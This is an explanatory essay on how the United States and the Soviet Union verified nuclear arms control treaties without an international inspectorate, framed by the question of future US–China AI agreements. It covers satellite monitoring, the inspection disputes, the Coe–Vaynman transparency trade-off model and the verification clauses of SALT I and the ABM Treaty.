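# Arms control without a central inspectorate: how the superpowers verified each other, and whether rival AI powers could do the same

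## What the treaties limited and what verification means

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. From 1972 to 2026, a series of agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union (after 1991, Russia) capped or abolished parts of their nuclear forces. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first of these in 1972. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missile, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, START I, cut long-range forces. The last agreement, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legally binding limit on either arsenal (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026).

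Neither superpower trusted the other, and neither had a court or an inspectorate to appeal to. Each watched the other's forces itself, at first only from outside, with satellites and other sensors. Later, each also sent its own officials to the other's bases and factories. Any limits on AI that the United States and China might one day agree on would also need a way for each to check the other. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of treaties prepared for the US Congress.

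### The weapons

A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts on an arc, much of it through space. Long-range ballistic missiles can fly more than 5,500 kilometres, far enough to carry a weapon from one superpower's territory to the other's. Those launched from land are called intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and those launched from submarines are called submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs).

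The launcher is the underground concrete silo, submarine tube, or heavy truck that fires the missile. Silos are large and don't move, so they are the easiest part of a nuclear force to count from orbit.

The warhead is the nuclear explosive. It sits at the front of the missile inside a re-entry vehicle, a cone that protects it from the heat of falling back through the air. Once the missile is in its silo, no satellite can see how many warheads it carries.

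A missile can carry several warheads and send each to a different target, using what are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). Counting launchers therefore no longer gave a count of weapons, since a hundred silos could hold a hundred warheads or a thousand. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons limited neither MIRVs nor warheads, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's official history. Fifteen years later, *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, reported that American officials still did not know whether the SS-18, the main heavy Soviet ICBM, carried ten warheads or fourteen or more.

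Mobile missiles raise a different difficulty because they travel on trucks or railway cars and may be gone the day after a satellite finds them. The Soviet SS-20, an intermediate-range missile with three warheads, was 56 feet (17 metres) long and would fit in a tunnel or a medium-sized building. Dewey noted that American satellites counted its canisters and its sliding-roof garages, not the missiles themselves.

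A heavy bomber is an aircraft that has the range to reach the other superpower and carries nuclear bombs or cruise missiles (pilotless weapons that fly on small wings). Bombers are kept at known airfields, but the number of weapons aboard can change overnight.

Negotiators use the term "treaty-limited item" for any object that an agreement counts. Much of their work was choosing items that the other side could see.

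### Watching and judging

Verification means judging, from the evidence that monitoring collects, whether the other party is keeping the agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) divides the process into five parts. The treaty text comes first, because it defines what a party may and may not have. Monitoring systems then gather data, analysts sort and compare it, and political leaders evaluate the result. If they find a breach, their government has to decide how to respond, for example by asking for an explanation, building up its own forces or leaving the treaty.

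The Congressional Research Service calls judging compliance more a political process than a technical one. An analyst can report a new building at a missile base, but whether the building breaks the treaty depends on wording that may be vague, evidence that is almost always incomplete, and how much risk a government will accept.

The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 (SORT) limited each side to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads but contained no agreed definition of which warheads counted. American and Russian inspectors were still learning a great deal from visits to each other's missile bases under START I, but neither side could use this evidence to verify SORT because each declared whatever number of warheads it wished to count. The limit also applied only on 31 December 2012, so neither side could violate it before then.

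Most of the evidence in every agreement came from national technical means (NTM), a state's own intelligence sensors, with which it checks a treaty without entering the other side's territory. Both governments would have run these sensors without any treaty, to follow each other's forces. The physicist Allan Krass, in a passage quoted by Glaser (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification*, called it "one of the great ironies of the Cold War" that techniques developed for war planning let two bitter rivals limit their weapons without on-site inspections. The sensors fall into four kinds:

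- Imagery: satellites photograph silos, shipyards and airfields. The first American series, Corona, returned more than 800,000 photographs by 1972.
- Radar: stations on land, on ships and on aircraft track missiles during test flights.
- Interception of radio signals: antennas on the ground and on satellites pick up military transmissions, including telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test.
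- Seismic and radiation sensors: seismometers register underground explosions, while other instruments detect the light, radiation or radioactive debris of a nuclear test.

It is hard for an outsider to judge how good these sensors were, and people with a case to make have exaggerated in both directions. Krass (1985), in *Verification*, complained of enthusiasts who claimed that satellites could read car licence plates from 200 kilometres up, and of "professional fear-mongers" who invented bizarre evasion schemes. It is fairly clear, though, that sensors work best where analysts already know to look. Dewey wrote that a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, went undetected for about 18 months because American intelligence was not looking for it. He was arguing for stricter checks, but the point does not depend on his politics.

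### How much certainty was enough

No agreement offers complete certainty, so a government has to decide how large a breach it must be able to catch, and how soon. During the SALT years American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. *SALT II*, a paper from the debate over the 1979 treaty of that name, states the reasoning bluntly: "Verification has no intrinsic value outside the value of SALT itself." The United States had to catch a covert attempt to build and suddenly deploy weapons in strategically significant numbers, or a trend that pointed that way, but not every small departure from the text. The treaty would have allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and ten hidden missiles would have added less than half of one per cent to that.

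Whether verification was adequate depended as much on how long a violation would take as on its size. In April 1979, after the United States had lost two listening posts in Iran, Defense Secretary Harold Brown said that the country would need about a year to regain the ability "to verify adequately", The New York Times reported. He did not think the gap was decisive, because the Soviet Union would need years to complete anything that might violate the treaty.

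The Reagan administration rejected the adequacy standard in the 1980s. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union would break provisions even where it gained no military advantage, and that the United States would suffer politically if it appeared to let Moscow violate treaties at will. They asked instead for "effective" verification, which meant catching militarily significant breaches in time and also lesser ones that might call for a political response. Dewey took the new word to mean an emphasis on on-site inspection. He thought the older standard rested on false assumptions, including that the mere possibility of detection would deter cheating and that any secret gains would be too small to matter. He pointed to the Krasnoyarsk radar and a new Soviet missile, the SS-25, as serious violations that the possibility of detection had not deterred.

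It is less clear that the standard itself changed much. Dewey reported with some alarm that on 24 August 1987, with an INF agreement in sight, the administration dropped its demand for continuous monitoring of a range of production, repair and storage sites. The treaty signed that December provided for such monitoring at one assembly plant in each country. Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser to Reagan, then testified for ratification. He claimed high but not perfect confidence that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without the United States getting some indication of it. A defender of SALT II could have said much the same in 1979, and the Congressional Research Service also finds the two standards quite similar in practice. The means of verification did change, since American officials now insisted on inspecting sites in person.

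The deeper objection to both standards was that detection is worth little if nobody acts on it. Many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s thought their government would lack the forces or the will to answer a Soviet violation, and concluded that no amount of monitoring could make the treaties worth having. Donald Rumsfeld, defending SORT as defense secretary in 2002, saw no need for detailed verification because he expected Moscow to comply. Both sides were going to cut their forces anyway, he told senators, so neither had a reason to cheat. Arguments about verification are thus often about the other party's intentions, or about whether to have a treaty at all. Frank Blackaby, director of the Stockholm institute that published Krass's book, made the latter point in its preface.

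### The agreements

The table covers seven bilateral agreements and two test bans open to other states. The limits come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's catalogue. The START I limits are in Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, and the New START limits are in an article by Good Authority, a political science site. "Data exchange" means that the parties regularly declare to each other the numbers, types and locations of their treaty-limited items. "Portal monitoring" means that one side permanently stations inspectors at the exits of the other side's factory.

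| Agreement | What it limited | Headline number | In force | Means of checking | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban (1963) | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Zero | 1963 to the present | NTM | Each party for itself |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Defences against long-range missiles | Two sites with 100 interceptor launchers each; one site under a 1974 protocol | 1972–2002 | NTM | The two parties |
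| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Launchers of ICBMs and SLBMs | ICBM launchers frozen at 1,054 (US) and 1,618 (USSR); up to 710 and 950 SLBM launchers | 1972–1977, then observed informally | NTM | The two parties |
| SALT II (1979) | Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 | Never | NTM, helped by a simple exchange of numbers | The two parties |
| INF (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Zero; almost 2,700 destroyed | June 1988–August 2019 | NTM, data exchanges, inspections, portal monitoring | The two parties |
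| START I (1991) | Long-range missiles, heavy bombers and their warheads | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | December 1994–December 2009 | NTM, data exchanges, telemetry, inspections, portal monitoring | The two parties |
| SORT (2002) | Deployed long-range warheads | At most 2,200 by the end of 2012 | 2003–2011 | None of its own | The two parties, through START I until 2009 |
| New START (2010) | Long-range missiles, launchers, heavy bombers and deployed warheads | 1,550 warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | February 2011–February 2026 | NTM, data exchanges, some telemetry, inspections | The two parties |
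| Comprehensive Test Ban (1996) | All nuclear explosions | Zero | Not yet in force | A shared sensor network with 337 planned stations and laboratories; NTM; inspections only after entry into force | International staff run the network; member states judge the data |

Two of these agreements have never taken legal effect because they lack the required ratifications. President Carter withdrew SALT II from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, although both sides said they would abide by it as long as the other did. The Comprehensive Test Ban must be ratified by 44 named states, and only 35 of them had done so by May 2025. The United States and China were among those that had not.

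At first, the superpowers had no access to each other's territory for inspections. In 1963 Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need, which is partly why that year's treaty left such tests legal. In 1972 they promised only not to interfere with each other's sensors and not to hide the relevant forces from them. The INF Treaty went much further, permanently stationing American inspectors outside a missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors outside one at Magna, Utah. Glaser puts the number of on-site inspections at about 850 under INF and more than 1,100 under START I.

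Later treaties required less verification. SORT included no checks, and New START had no resident inspectors and only two types of inspection, compared with twelve under START I. The Congressional Research Service attributes this partly to better relations between the two countries and partly to what the earlier inspections had taught. After fifteen years of counting Russian missiles, American officials worried far less that Russia had hidden some.

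In all the bilateral agreements, the people who checked compliance worked for one of the two parties. The Comprehensive Test Ban differs in part. An international staff does the monitoring, running the sensors and sending the data to every member state, but each state does its own verification by deciding whether an event was a nuclear test. For their missiles, the superpowers did both jobs themselves rather than give them to an international agency, chiefly because neither wanted outsiders inside its nuclear forces.

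## Deciding who checks: why the superpowers refused an international inspectorate

The first plan for controlling nuclear weapons depended on a third-party inspectorate, an international organisation whose staff inspect on behalf of all the parties to an agreement. The superpowers later did without one. Between 1946 and 1978, governments proposed such bodies for atomic energy, nuclear tests and satellite photography, but each time at least one superpower refused to come under the proposed body. Both accepted an inspectorate only for other countries.

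### From the Baruch Plan to the French satellite agency

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose safeguards "by way of inspection and other means". According to Mayhew and colleagues, a board of American consultants reported in March that inspection alone would not be enough while national governments ran their own atomic industries. In June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of the industry and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

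Baruch also wanted to put the punishment of violators beyond the veto, which lets any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council block a decision. Moscow objected to this above all. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead to ban and destroy the bombs first and set up controls afterwards, with the veto intact. This suited the Soviet Union, which had no bombs to destroy. But its objection to losing the veto had some force, because Western governments and their friends had a majority in the UN, and Moscow could not have stopped an authority outside the veto. The commission went on arguing about where inspectors could go and what they could measure until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The General Assembly dissolved it in 1952.

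Talks on a nuclear test ban began in Geneva in 1958, and the negotiators planned an international control organisation with its own seismic stations. The stations could detect small underground tremors but could not always distinguish explosions from earthquakes, so the Western side wanted teams to visit some of the sites. The two sides argued first about whether Moscow could veto a visit, and then about a yearly quota. In 1960 the United States asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. In March 1961 Soviet negotiators demanded that a council of three (one Western member, one from the Soviet bloc and one neutral), each with a veto, run the organisation instead of a single administrator. By the end of that year they had withdrawn the offer of inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, revived it in December 1962 at two or three a year.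 The bargaining stopped after the Americans came down to eight or ten and then to seven.

Krass, in his chapter *Technology and politics*, gives reasons to doubt that the difference between three and seven inspections was the real obstacle. American planners in 1963 had in mind a team of about 20 people who would spend roughly six weeks at each site with several tonnes of equipment. To prove that a deep explosion had taken place, the team would also have had to drill. The area to search was then about 500 square kilometres. Krass assumed only 100 and still found that a single borehole had at best one chance in 250 of hitting the fractured rock, though he warned against taking the calculation too seriously. Most of the visits would have been to Soviet Central Asia, where earthquakes are frequent and the Soviet Union had some of its most sensitive military sites.

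Averell Harriman, who negotiated the 1963 treaty for the United States, testified ten years later that some American experts had thought three spot checks a year would be enough to deter cheating. But after seeing what the experts would demand at each site, he said he was satisfied that "we would never have come to an agreement" on what the inspections needed.

Both governments did support one inspectorate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors to compare a country's declared nuclear material with its records, take samples, and install seals and cameras. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept these checks on all their peaceful nuclear activities, but the five recognised nuclear powers need not. The United States and the Soviet Union later voluntarily opened some civilian plants to the agency, but not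 their arsenals.

Krass points out that the other states agreed to inspections because Washington controlled a technology they wanted, and inspections seemed a small concession in return. Nobody had comparable leverage over the superpowers. Krass doubts that governments would have created the agency in 1957 if its only task had been to stop the spread of weapons. States that accepted inspections could still refuse particular inspectors, and the agency needed their permission for any investigation beyond routine visits. To check a worldwide ban on making bomb material, the agency would have had to enter military plants and, by one estimate, renegotiate some 50 agreements.

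France made the last proposal in 1978, at a UN special session on disarmament. Its International Satellite Monitoring Agency would have helped any group of states check an agreement. A UN study published in 1983 found the idea lawful and technically feasible, at a cost of less than one per cent of the world's yearly spending on arms. The agency could start by processing images and acquire its own satellites later. The Soviet representative answered that a monitoring body attached to no particular treaty would "simply create the appearance of doing something". The American representative called the idea premature and costly. In 1982 the Warsaw Pact states voted as a bloc against even requesting a further report, and the agency was never created.

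Krass thought the two leading space powers were reluctant to give up any of their dominance. That is probably most of the explanation, but he also saw practical problems. Satellite interpreters came from military intelligence, and unlike seismology, the field had no international profession to recruit from. If an international agency handed out raw pictures, only the technically advanced states could read them, but if it interpreted the pictures itself, states could suspect its analysts of bias.

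### Espionage and the closed society

*The Faces of Verification* (Perry 1977), a conference paper by a Rand Corporation analyst, reports that from 1946 to 1970 the United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection in all its arms talks with Moscow. The Soviet Union usually justified its refusals by saying that inspection before general and complete disarmament was only an excuse for spying.

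The Soviet fear of inspection at home seems to have been genuine. Soviet negotiators did accept inspection elsewhere, in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which lets each party inspect the others' stations on a continent where nobody kept missiles. American officials concluded in 1963 that Moscow mainly worried that access to Soviet territory might show the United States what to aim at in an attack on Soviet nuclear forces.

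The Soviet Union also had more to lose from inspections than the United States, because it was the more closed society. John Newhouse, a historian of the SALT talks whom Perry quotes, thought Moscow's position was partly due to "the small benefits" of direct access to a country that concealed little. In 1951, analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) expected inspections to teach the United States more about general conditions in the Soviet Union than the Soviets would learn about those in America, but they thought the Soviet side would "gain heavily" on atomic research.

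The IAEA's record only partly answers the fear that international inspectors would spy. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes a historian of the agency, who writes that states feared, and still fear, industrial espionage by its inspectors. It also quotes the agency's statement that nobody has substantiated an unauthorised disclosure of safeguards information since 1970, and that no inspected government has complained of one. This is reassuring about civilian plants, but it is weaker evidence about missile bases, which the agency did not inspect. The lack of complaints also doesn't rule out leaks that governments never discovered.

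The UN inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, however, show that international control does not guarantee that inspections won't be used against the inspected state. According to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq was a weak state whose government Washington was trying to overthrow, so the case may exaggerate the danger to a superpower.

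Fear of espionage explains why Moscow refused inspectors of any kind, but not why the two powers chose each other's officials when they finally admitted inspectors. A neutral inspector who reported only whether a state was complying should have been less dangerous than an officer from the other side.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman, two American political scientists, offer the most careful account of when rivals will accept inspection. In their model one state, A, watches another, B, which may arm in secret. B will keep an agreement only if A is likely enough to catch it cheating. If A relies on its own sensors, an agreement is possible when

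δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

Here τ is the chance that A detects an attempt to arm, λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds within one period, and k is what the attempt costs B. S is the total value the two sides save by having an agreement. W is what B could expect once it had the new weapons, V is what it could expect if the agreement collapsed, and δ is the weight both sides give to the next period. The right-hand side is B's net gain from trying to cheat. The left-hand side is the most A can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the weapons appear or because A detects the attempt. Better sensors raise τ and make agreement easier.

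Inspections also raise τ, but they show A other things, such as how to attack the base. If A learns enough, it will do better by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement, and B will foresee this and refuse inspections. Transparency therefore has a maximum as well as a minimum, and no agreement is possible when the minimum exceeds the maximum. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military value, some level of inspection would always support an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat.

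This implies that the superpowers would agree to limits without inspectors where each side's own sensors were good enough, accept inspectors where a visit would reveal little else, and otherwise reach no agreement. The record fits fairly well. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing missile numbers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately worried that inspectors would learn about American warheads. Eight years later SALT I limited much the same forces without inspectors, because each side could now count the other's launchers by satellite.

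According to Perry's chronology, some American officials argued as early as 1965 that the United States could check missile launchers without on-site inspections. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, said so publicly in October 1967, and from July 1968 the government was privately prepared to drop inspections. It kept asking for them until Moscow ruled them out in 1970. Confidence in their own sensors thus gave the Americans a real reason to do without inspectors. It was at most a convenient reason for the Soviets, though Khrushchev had suggested to the Belgian foreign minister in July 1963 that satellites could replace inspectors under a test ban.

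The argument also works outside the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman apply it to the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, and spies could easily see them. Britain opposed inspections partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

This explanation could be circular, because it is easy to call the trade-off mild wherever a treaty followed. The explanation depends on what officials believed before they signed, and there is little internal evidence from the Soviet side until the 1980s. The INF negotiations are the best test because officials on both sides left a record of changing their minds.

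### Washington balks at its own proposal

During the INF talks the United States demanded what became known as "anytime, anywhere" inspections, with almost unrestricted access to any missile-related site. Coe and Vaynman date the demand to the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, when the Soviet Union rejected it. The National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes an "any time and place" proposal of March 1987, which the Soviets accepted, to the Americans' surprise. In April Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, himself proposed highly intrusive checks to the American secretary of state. Yuli Vorontsov, who led the Soviet delegation, pointed out that the Americans wanted inspectors only at the factory gates, while Moscow was offering to let them inside.

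American officials now had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, including stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The CIA recommended having no inspections at all. Some officials called the inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviet Union demand to inspect the factory that made the breakfast cereal.

Washington retreated in August, as Dewey complained at the time. Time reported that Gennadi Gerasimov, a Soviet spokesman, praised the softer American position. The treaty allowed short-notice inspections only at specified sites. *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, the government's explanation of the treaty, published by the Federation of American Scientists, presents this limit as a way to check Soviet compliance while protecting American and allied forces and intelligence sites not covered by the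 treaty. William Burns, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress in 1988 that inspection anywhere at any time "unnecessarily places at risk U.S. national security interests".

The earlier American demands for inspection may not all have been sincere. The United States had sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and so give the Americans the moral high ground. In 1984 the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies opposed a proposal of this kind for a chemical weapons treaty, because they did not think the United States should offer terms it could not accept.

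Soviet leaders were meanwhile deciding that their own fears had been exaggerated. In August 1986 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed inspections of conventional forces in Europe. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, objected that the Americans would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The politicians overruled him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the leadership had come to believe the military was resisting inspections to hide waste and incompetence, which inspectors could expose without changing the balance of power. Much of the evidence comes from memoirs by the side that won the argument, so it probably makes the generals look worse than they were. It still suggests that Soviet officers had cited espionage partly to hide things from their own government.

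Domestic change may deserve more weight than it has in the model. According to the New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's 2026 book, uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest can create opportunities for arms control and affect how the parties monitor it. Gorbachev's coming to power in 1985 would be an example.

### Why each side sent its own officials

Under the INF Treaty the superpowers accepted each other's inspectors, but they still did not want international ones. In principle, Coe and Vaynman write, a third party could remove the trade-off by entering the sites and revealing only whether the state was complying. But both sides would have to trust it, and each might fear that the agency would side with the other and keep quiet about cheating, or that the other's spies would infiltrate the agency. Rival AI powers would face the same difficulty.

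The best-documented reason the superpowers refused an international body in particular is that they wanted to control the verdict. During the test-ban talks, negotiators discussed a commission that would judge independently whether the evidence justified an inspection. Influential members of the US Congress were very reluctant to let foreigners overrule American experts. Krass quotes a senator who insisted that no other group of people "can overrule any decision made by our scientists". The Soviet Union demanded a three-member council in 1961 for the same reason.

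The superpowers' decision to judge each other's compliance themselves had a drawback. A government may refuse a visit to protect a legitimate secret, or because it thinks the other side only wants to embarrass it, but in a two-party treaty a refusal looks like an admission of guilt. Krass argued that an impartial commission could ease this problem by weighing the evidence before anyone demanded an inspection.

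Sovereignty explains less of the refusal than the speeches suggest. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state in the late 1920s, declared that his country would "not tolerate the supervision of any outside body" over its navy, and Soviet negotiators later made sovereign rights their first principle of verification. Yet after 1987 both governments let foreign officers live beside their missile plants. They no longer objected to foreigners on their soil, but they still objected to an authority above them, and that objection is hard to separate from the wish to control the judgment about compliance.

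Secrecy limited what inspectors of any nationality could check, and *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) points out that checking the warheads themselves would have required more intrusive measures than the nuclear powers would accept. An international staff made this harder. American and Soviet officials already knew how to build a warhead, but some of an agency's inspectors would come from countries that did not, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers to help such countries acquire the bomb. Sharing satellite pictures would also have revealed what the cameras could do, which both governments kept secret.

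Two parties could also bargain more simply than a hundred. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator of the INF Treaty, wrote in his memoirs that the United States had to accept whatever monitoring it wished to impose on the Soviet Union. This gave each side a reason to ask only for monitoring it could accept itself. In a larger treaty, every member could claim the same rights, whatever it had to offer in return. Krass mocked the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 for entitling the United States and Mauritius to inspect each other's installations on the Moon. He also warned that American consent to cooperative checks with Moscow would not imply consent to the same checks by everyone. Simpler bargaining is a plausible reason for the superpowers' choice, but there is less evidence that it influenced the negotiators than that concern about the verdict on compliance did.

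### The objection from states without satellites

Many other governments disliked this arrangement. Only a few states could afford reconnaissance satellites, and the rest had to take the word of the powers that owned them. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States detected what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa. Two years later an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded an ambiguous flash over the South Atlantic. The American government kept the data secret. At least two panels of American experts concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion, while a group at the US Naval Research Laboratory concluded that it was.

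Angola, Mozambique and Zimbabwe had more reason than most countries to fear a South African bomb, but they could not judge for themselves whether the flash was a nuclear test. Krass thought this mattered more than who was right in the scientific dispute. If an international satellite had recorded the flash, any state could have analysed the data, and nobody could have suspected Washington of suppressing an inconvenient answer.

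International fact-finding could work when the host country wanted it. In 1984 Iran invited UN experts to investigate its charge that Iraq had used chemical weapons. They visited the sites, took samples and concluded unequivocally that chemical weapons had been used, though they could not say by whom. In an earlier inquiry into alleged chemical attacks in Indochina, experts never reached the sites and their report was inconclusive.

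The complaint is strongest for test bans and non-proliferation, where every state is bound and has an interest in whether the others comply. It is weaker for SALT and START, which limited only the two parties' weapons. Other countries were within range of those weapons, but they had no obligations of their own that a biased judge could misjudge.

### Partial exceptions

Some other states took part in the bilateral checks. The INF Treaty allowed inspections in the European countries where the two powers had based their missiles. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States recognised twelve successor states as parties to the treaty, six of which had sites to inspect. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan had one each and stopped taking part once those sites were gone. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine divided the inspections of American sites among themselves. The same four had the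 right to inspect in the United States under START I, and all of them took part, although Russians carried out most of the visits. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up the last nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996, so from then on officials of non-nuclear states were inspecting American missile bases, though as successors to one of the two original parties rather than as neutral outsiders.

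The Trilateral Initiative came closer to an international inspectorate. In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began to study how the agency could verify plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes. Some of this material was still in the form of weapon components, whose shape and mass were secret, so the agency's inspectors could not simply measure it and read the results.

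Experts from the three sides worked on an "information barrier". Instruments would measure a sealed container, and a closed computer would compare the readings with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The inspector would see only a light, green if the container passed and red if it failed. This came close to the third party that Coe and Vaynman describe, which learns only whether a state is complying. It also created a new problem, because the inspectors had to be sure that the host had not rigged the equipment, and the host had to be sure that the equipment was not storing its secrets.

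By 2002 the three sides had built prototypes and drafted a model legal agreement. The Initiative ended that year, and neither government ever placed material under it.

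## Limiting what satellites can count: the ABM Treaty and SALT

After Moscow ruled out inspectors in 1970, the SALT negotiators could usefully limit only what each side could count from outside the other's territory. Satellites could photograph silos, missile submarines and large radars, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose or spare missiles in a warehouse. The Congressional Research Service (1982) wrote that SALT I limited launchers rather than missiles or warheads partly because of what the two sides could monitor.

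### What went into the 1972 agreements

The Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. It also capped submarine missile tubes. The Soviet Union could go from 740 tubes to 950 only by retiring an older launcher for each new tube, and the United States could go from 656 to 710 on the same terms.

American satellites were good at this kind of counting. *Arms control and satellites*, an article in The Space Review, draws on declassified files of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the satellites. Corona covered large areas at low resolution and found new sites, and Gambit took detailed pictures of a few of them. Hexagon, first launched in June 1971, was designed to match Corona's coverage and Gambit's detail. In 1968 analysts reported that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year, confident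 that Corona would have shown them.

The ABM Treaty allowed each side two missile-defence sites, and Hexagon would have caught a third under construction. Other satellites picked up signals from new radars. It was much harder to tell whether the Soviet Union was secretly upgrading its anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down ballistic missiles. Major General Lew Allen of the NRO warned in August 1972 that photographs would reveal little, and that the Soviet military often tested anti-aircraft missiles without telemetry. Because sensors might record a test but could not examine a design, the American delegation had stated which tests it would treat as evidence, such as testing an anti-aircraft missile together with a re-entry vehicle.

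The agreements left out some of the weapons that worried both governments most. The United States wanted to ban mobile ICBMs but withdrew its proposal six days before the signing. It said only that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

MIRVs were even harder to limit. In October 1969 American officials considered stopping MIRV tests by banning the release of several objects in space. But American reconnaissance satellites also released several objects, because they returned exposed film to Earth in capsules. Corona and Gambit carried two capsules each, and Hexagon would carry four. Allen, then a colonel, reported that time and place of release, weight, drag and propulsion did not distinguish film capsules from warheads clearly enough for a verifiable ban. Another obstacle was that the United States was about to put MIRVs on its own missiles. An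 NRO officer also worried that a ban would stop only the Americans, since Congress would never pay for secret tests.

This way of choosing limits had a drawback. In *Breakout*, a secret Rand Corporation draft written for the US arms control agency around 1976, Harris thought negotiators were tempted to restrict what they could verify even when other things, such as the accuracy of warheads, mattered more. The growth in warhead numbers during the 1970s supports his view. Humphrey, a Republican senator who opposed SALT II, estimated in his article *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* (1980) that the United States had added about 6,000 warheads since 1970 without adding any missile launchers.

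### Three paragraphs and an exemption

Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement consist of the same three paragraphs, apart from the name of the agreement. The paragraphs total fewer than 120 words in the text of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) published by the Federation of American Scientists.

The first paragraph provides that each party "shall use national technical means of verification at its disposal". This made each side's own sensors the agreed way of checking compliance and gave them a legal standing that spying had never had. But the parties had to use them "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law", and the two countries disagreed about what those principles were. A Soviet writer had argued in 1960 that espionage from orbit was illegal, and Soviet officials continued to distinguish it from peaceful observation.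 Harris's draft warned that Moscow could invoke this distinction whenever it wanted to attack an American satellite. The opposing argument was that reconnaissance satellites had flown unimpeded for about 14 years, which might have made them lawful by custom. A Soviet scholar had also written in 1974 that both sides would check SALT "primarily by satellite". The danger was probably smaller than Harris's draft suggested, though no document had removed it.

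The second paragraph forbids each party to interfere with the other's national technical means. The Soviet Union had tested anti-satellite weapons in October 1970, and the French press then reported that someone had interfered with an American satellite. The NRO had no sign of interference, but the reports made NATO governments anxious for such a clause. The paragraph does not mention anti-satellite weapons, so it leaves open whether developing them counts as interference. It also protects the sensors only when they are verifying the agreement. Harris pointed out that the same satellites helped to choose targets and follow regional wars, and that the clause might not cover them in those roles.

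The third paragraph forbids "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". Because a measure must be both deliberate and an impediment to verification, the ban does not cover bad weather, ordinary secrecy or hiding things that the agreement does not limit. The paragraph also exempts both sides from having to change their "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". Soviet negotiators had raised this idea in informal talks late in 1970, when they spoke of banning only concealment that departed from established building practice.

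The exemption meant that a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. A new roof might break the agreement, but only if the other side could show that it was deliberate concealment that impeded verification. The American delegation was uneasy enough to state for the record, under the heading "Covered Facilities", that it attached importance to applying Article V to the fitting out and berthing of submarines. Harris took the exemption to protect any Soviet camouflage already in use in May 1972.

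### Why the treaties never mention satellites

The treaties use the phrase "national technical means" without defining it, because the American intelligence agencies did not want their government to admit that it had reconnaissance satellites. Officials called such an admission a "fact of" statement. They were willing to rely on the satellites, and even to let the Soviet Union know this, as long as the government did not admit it.

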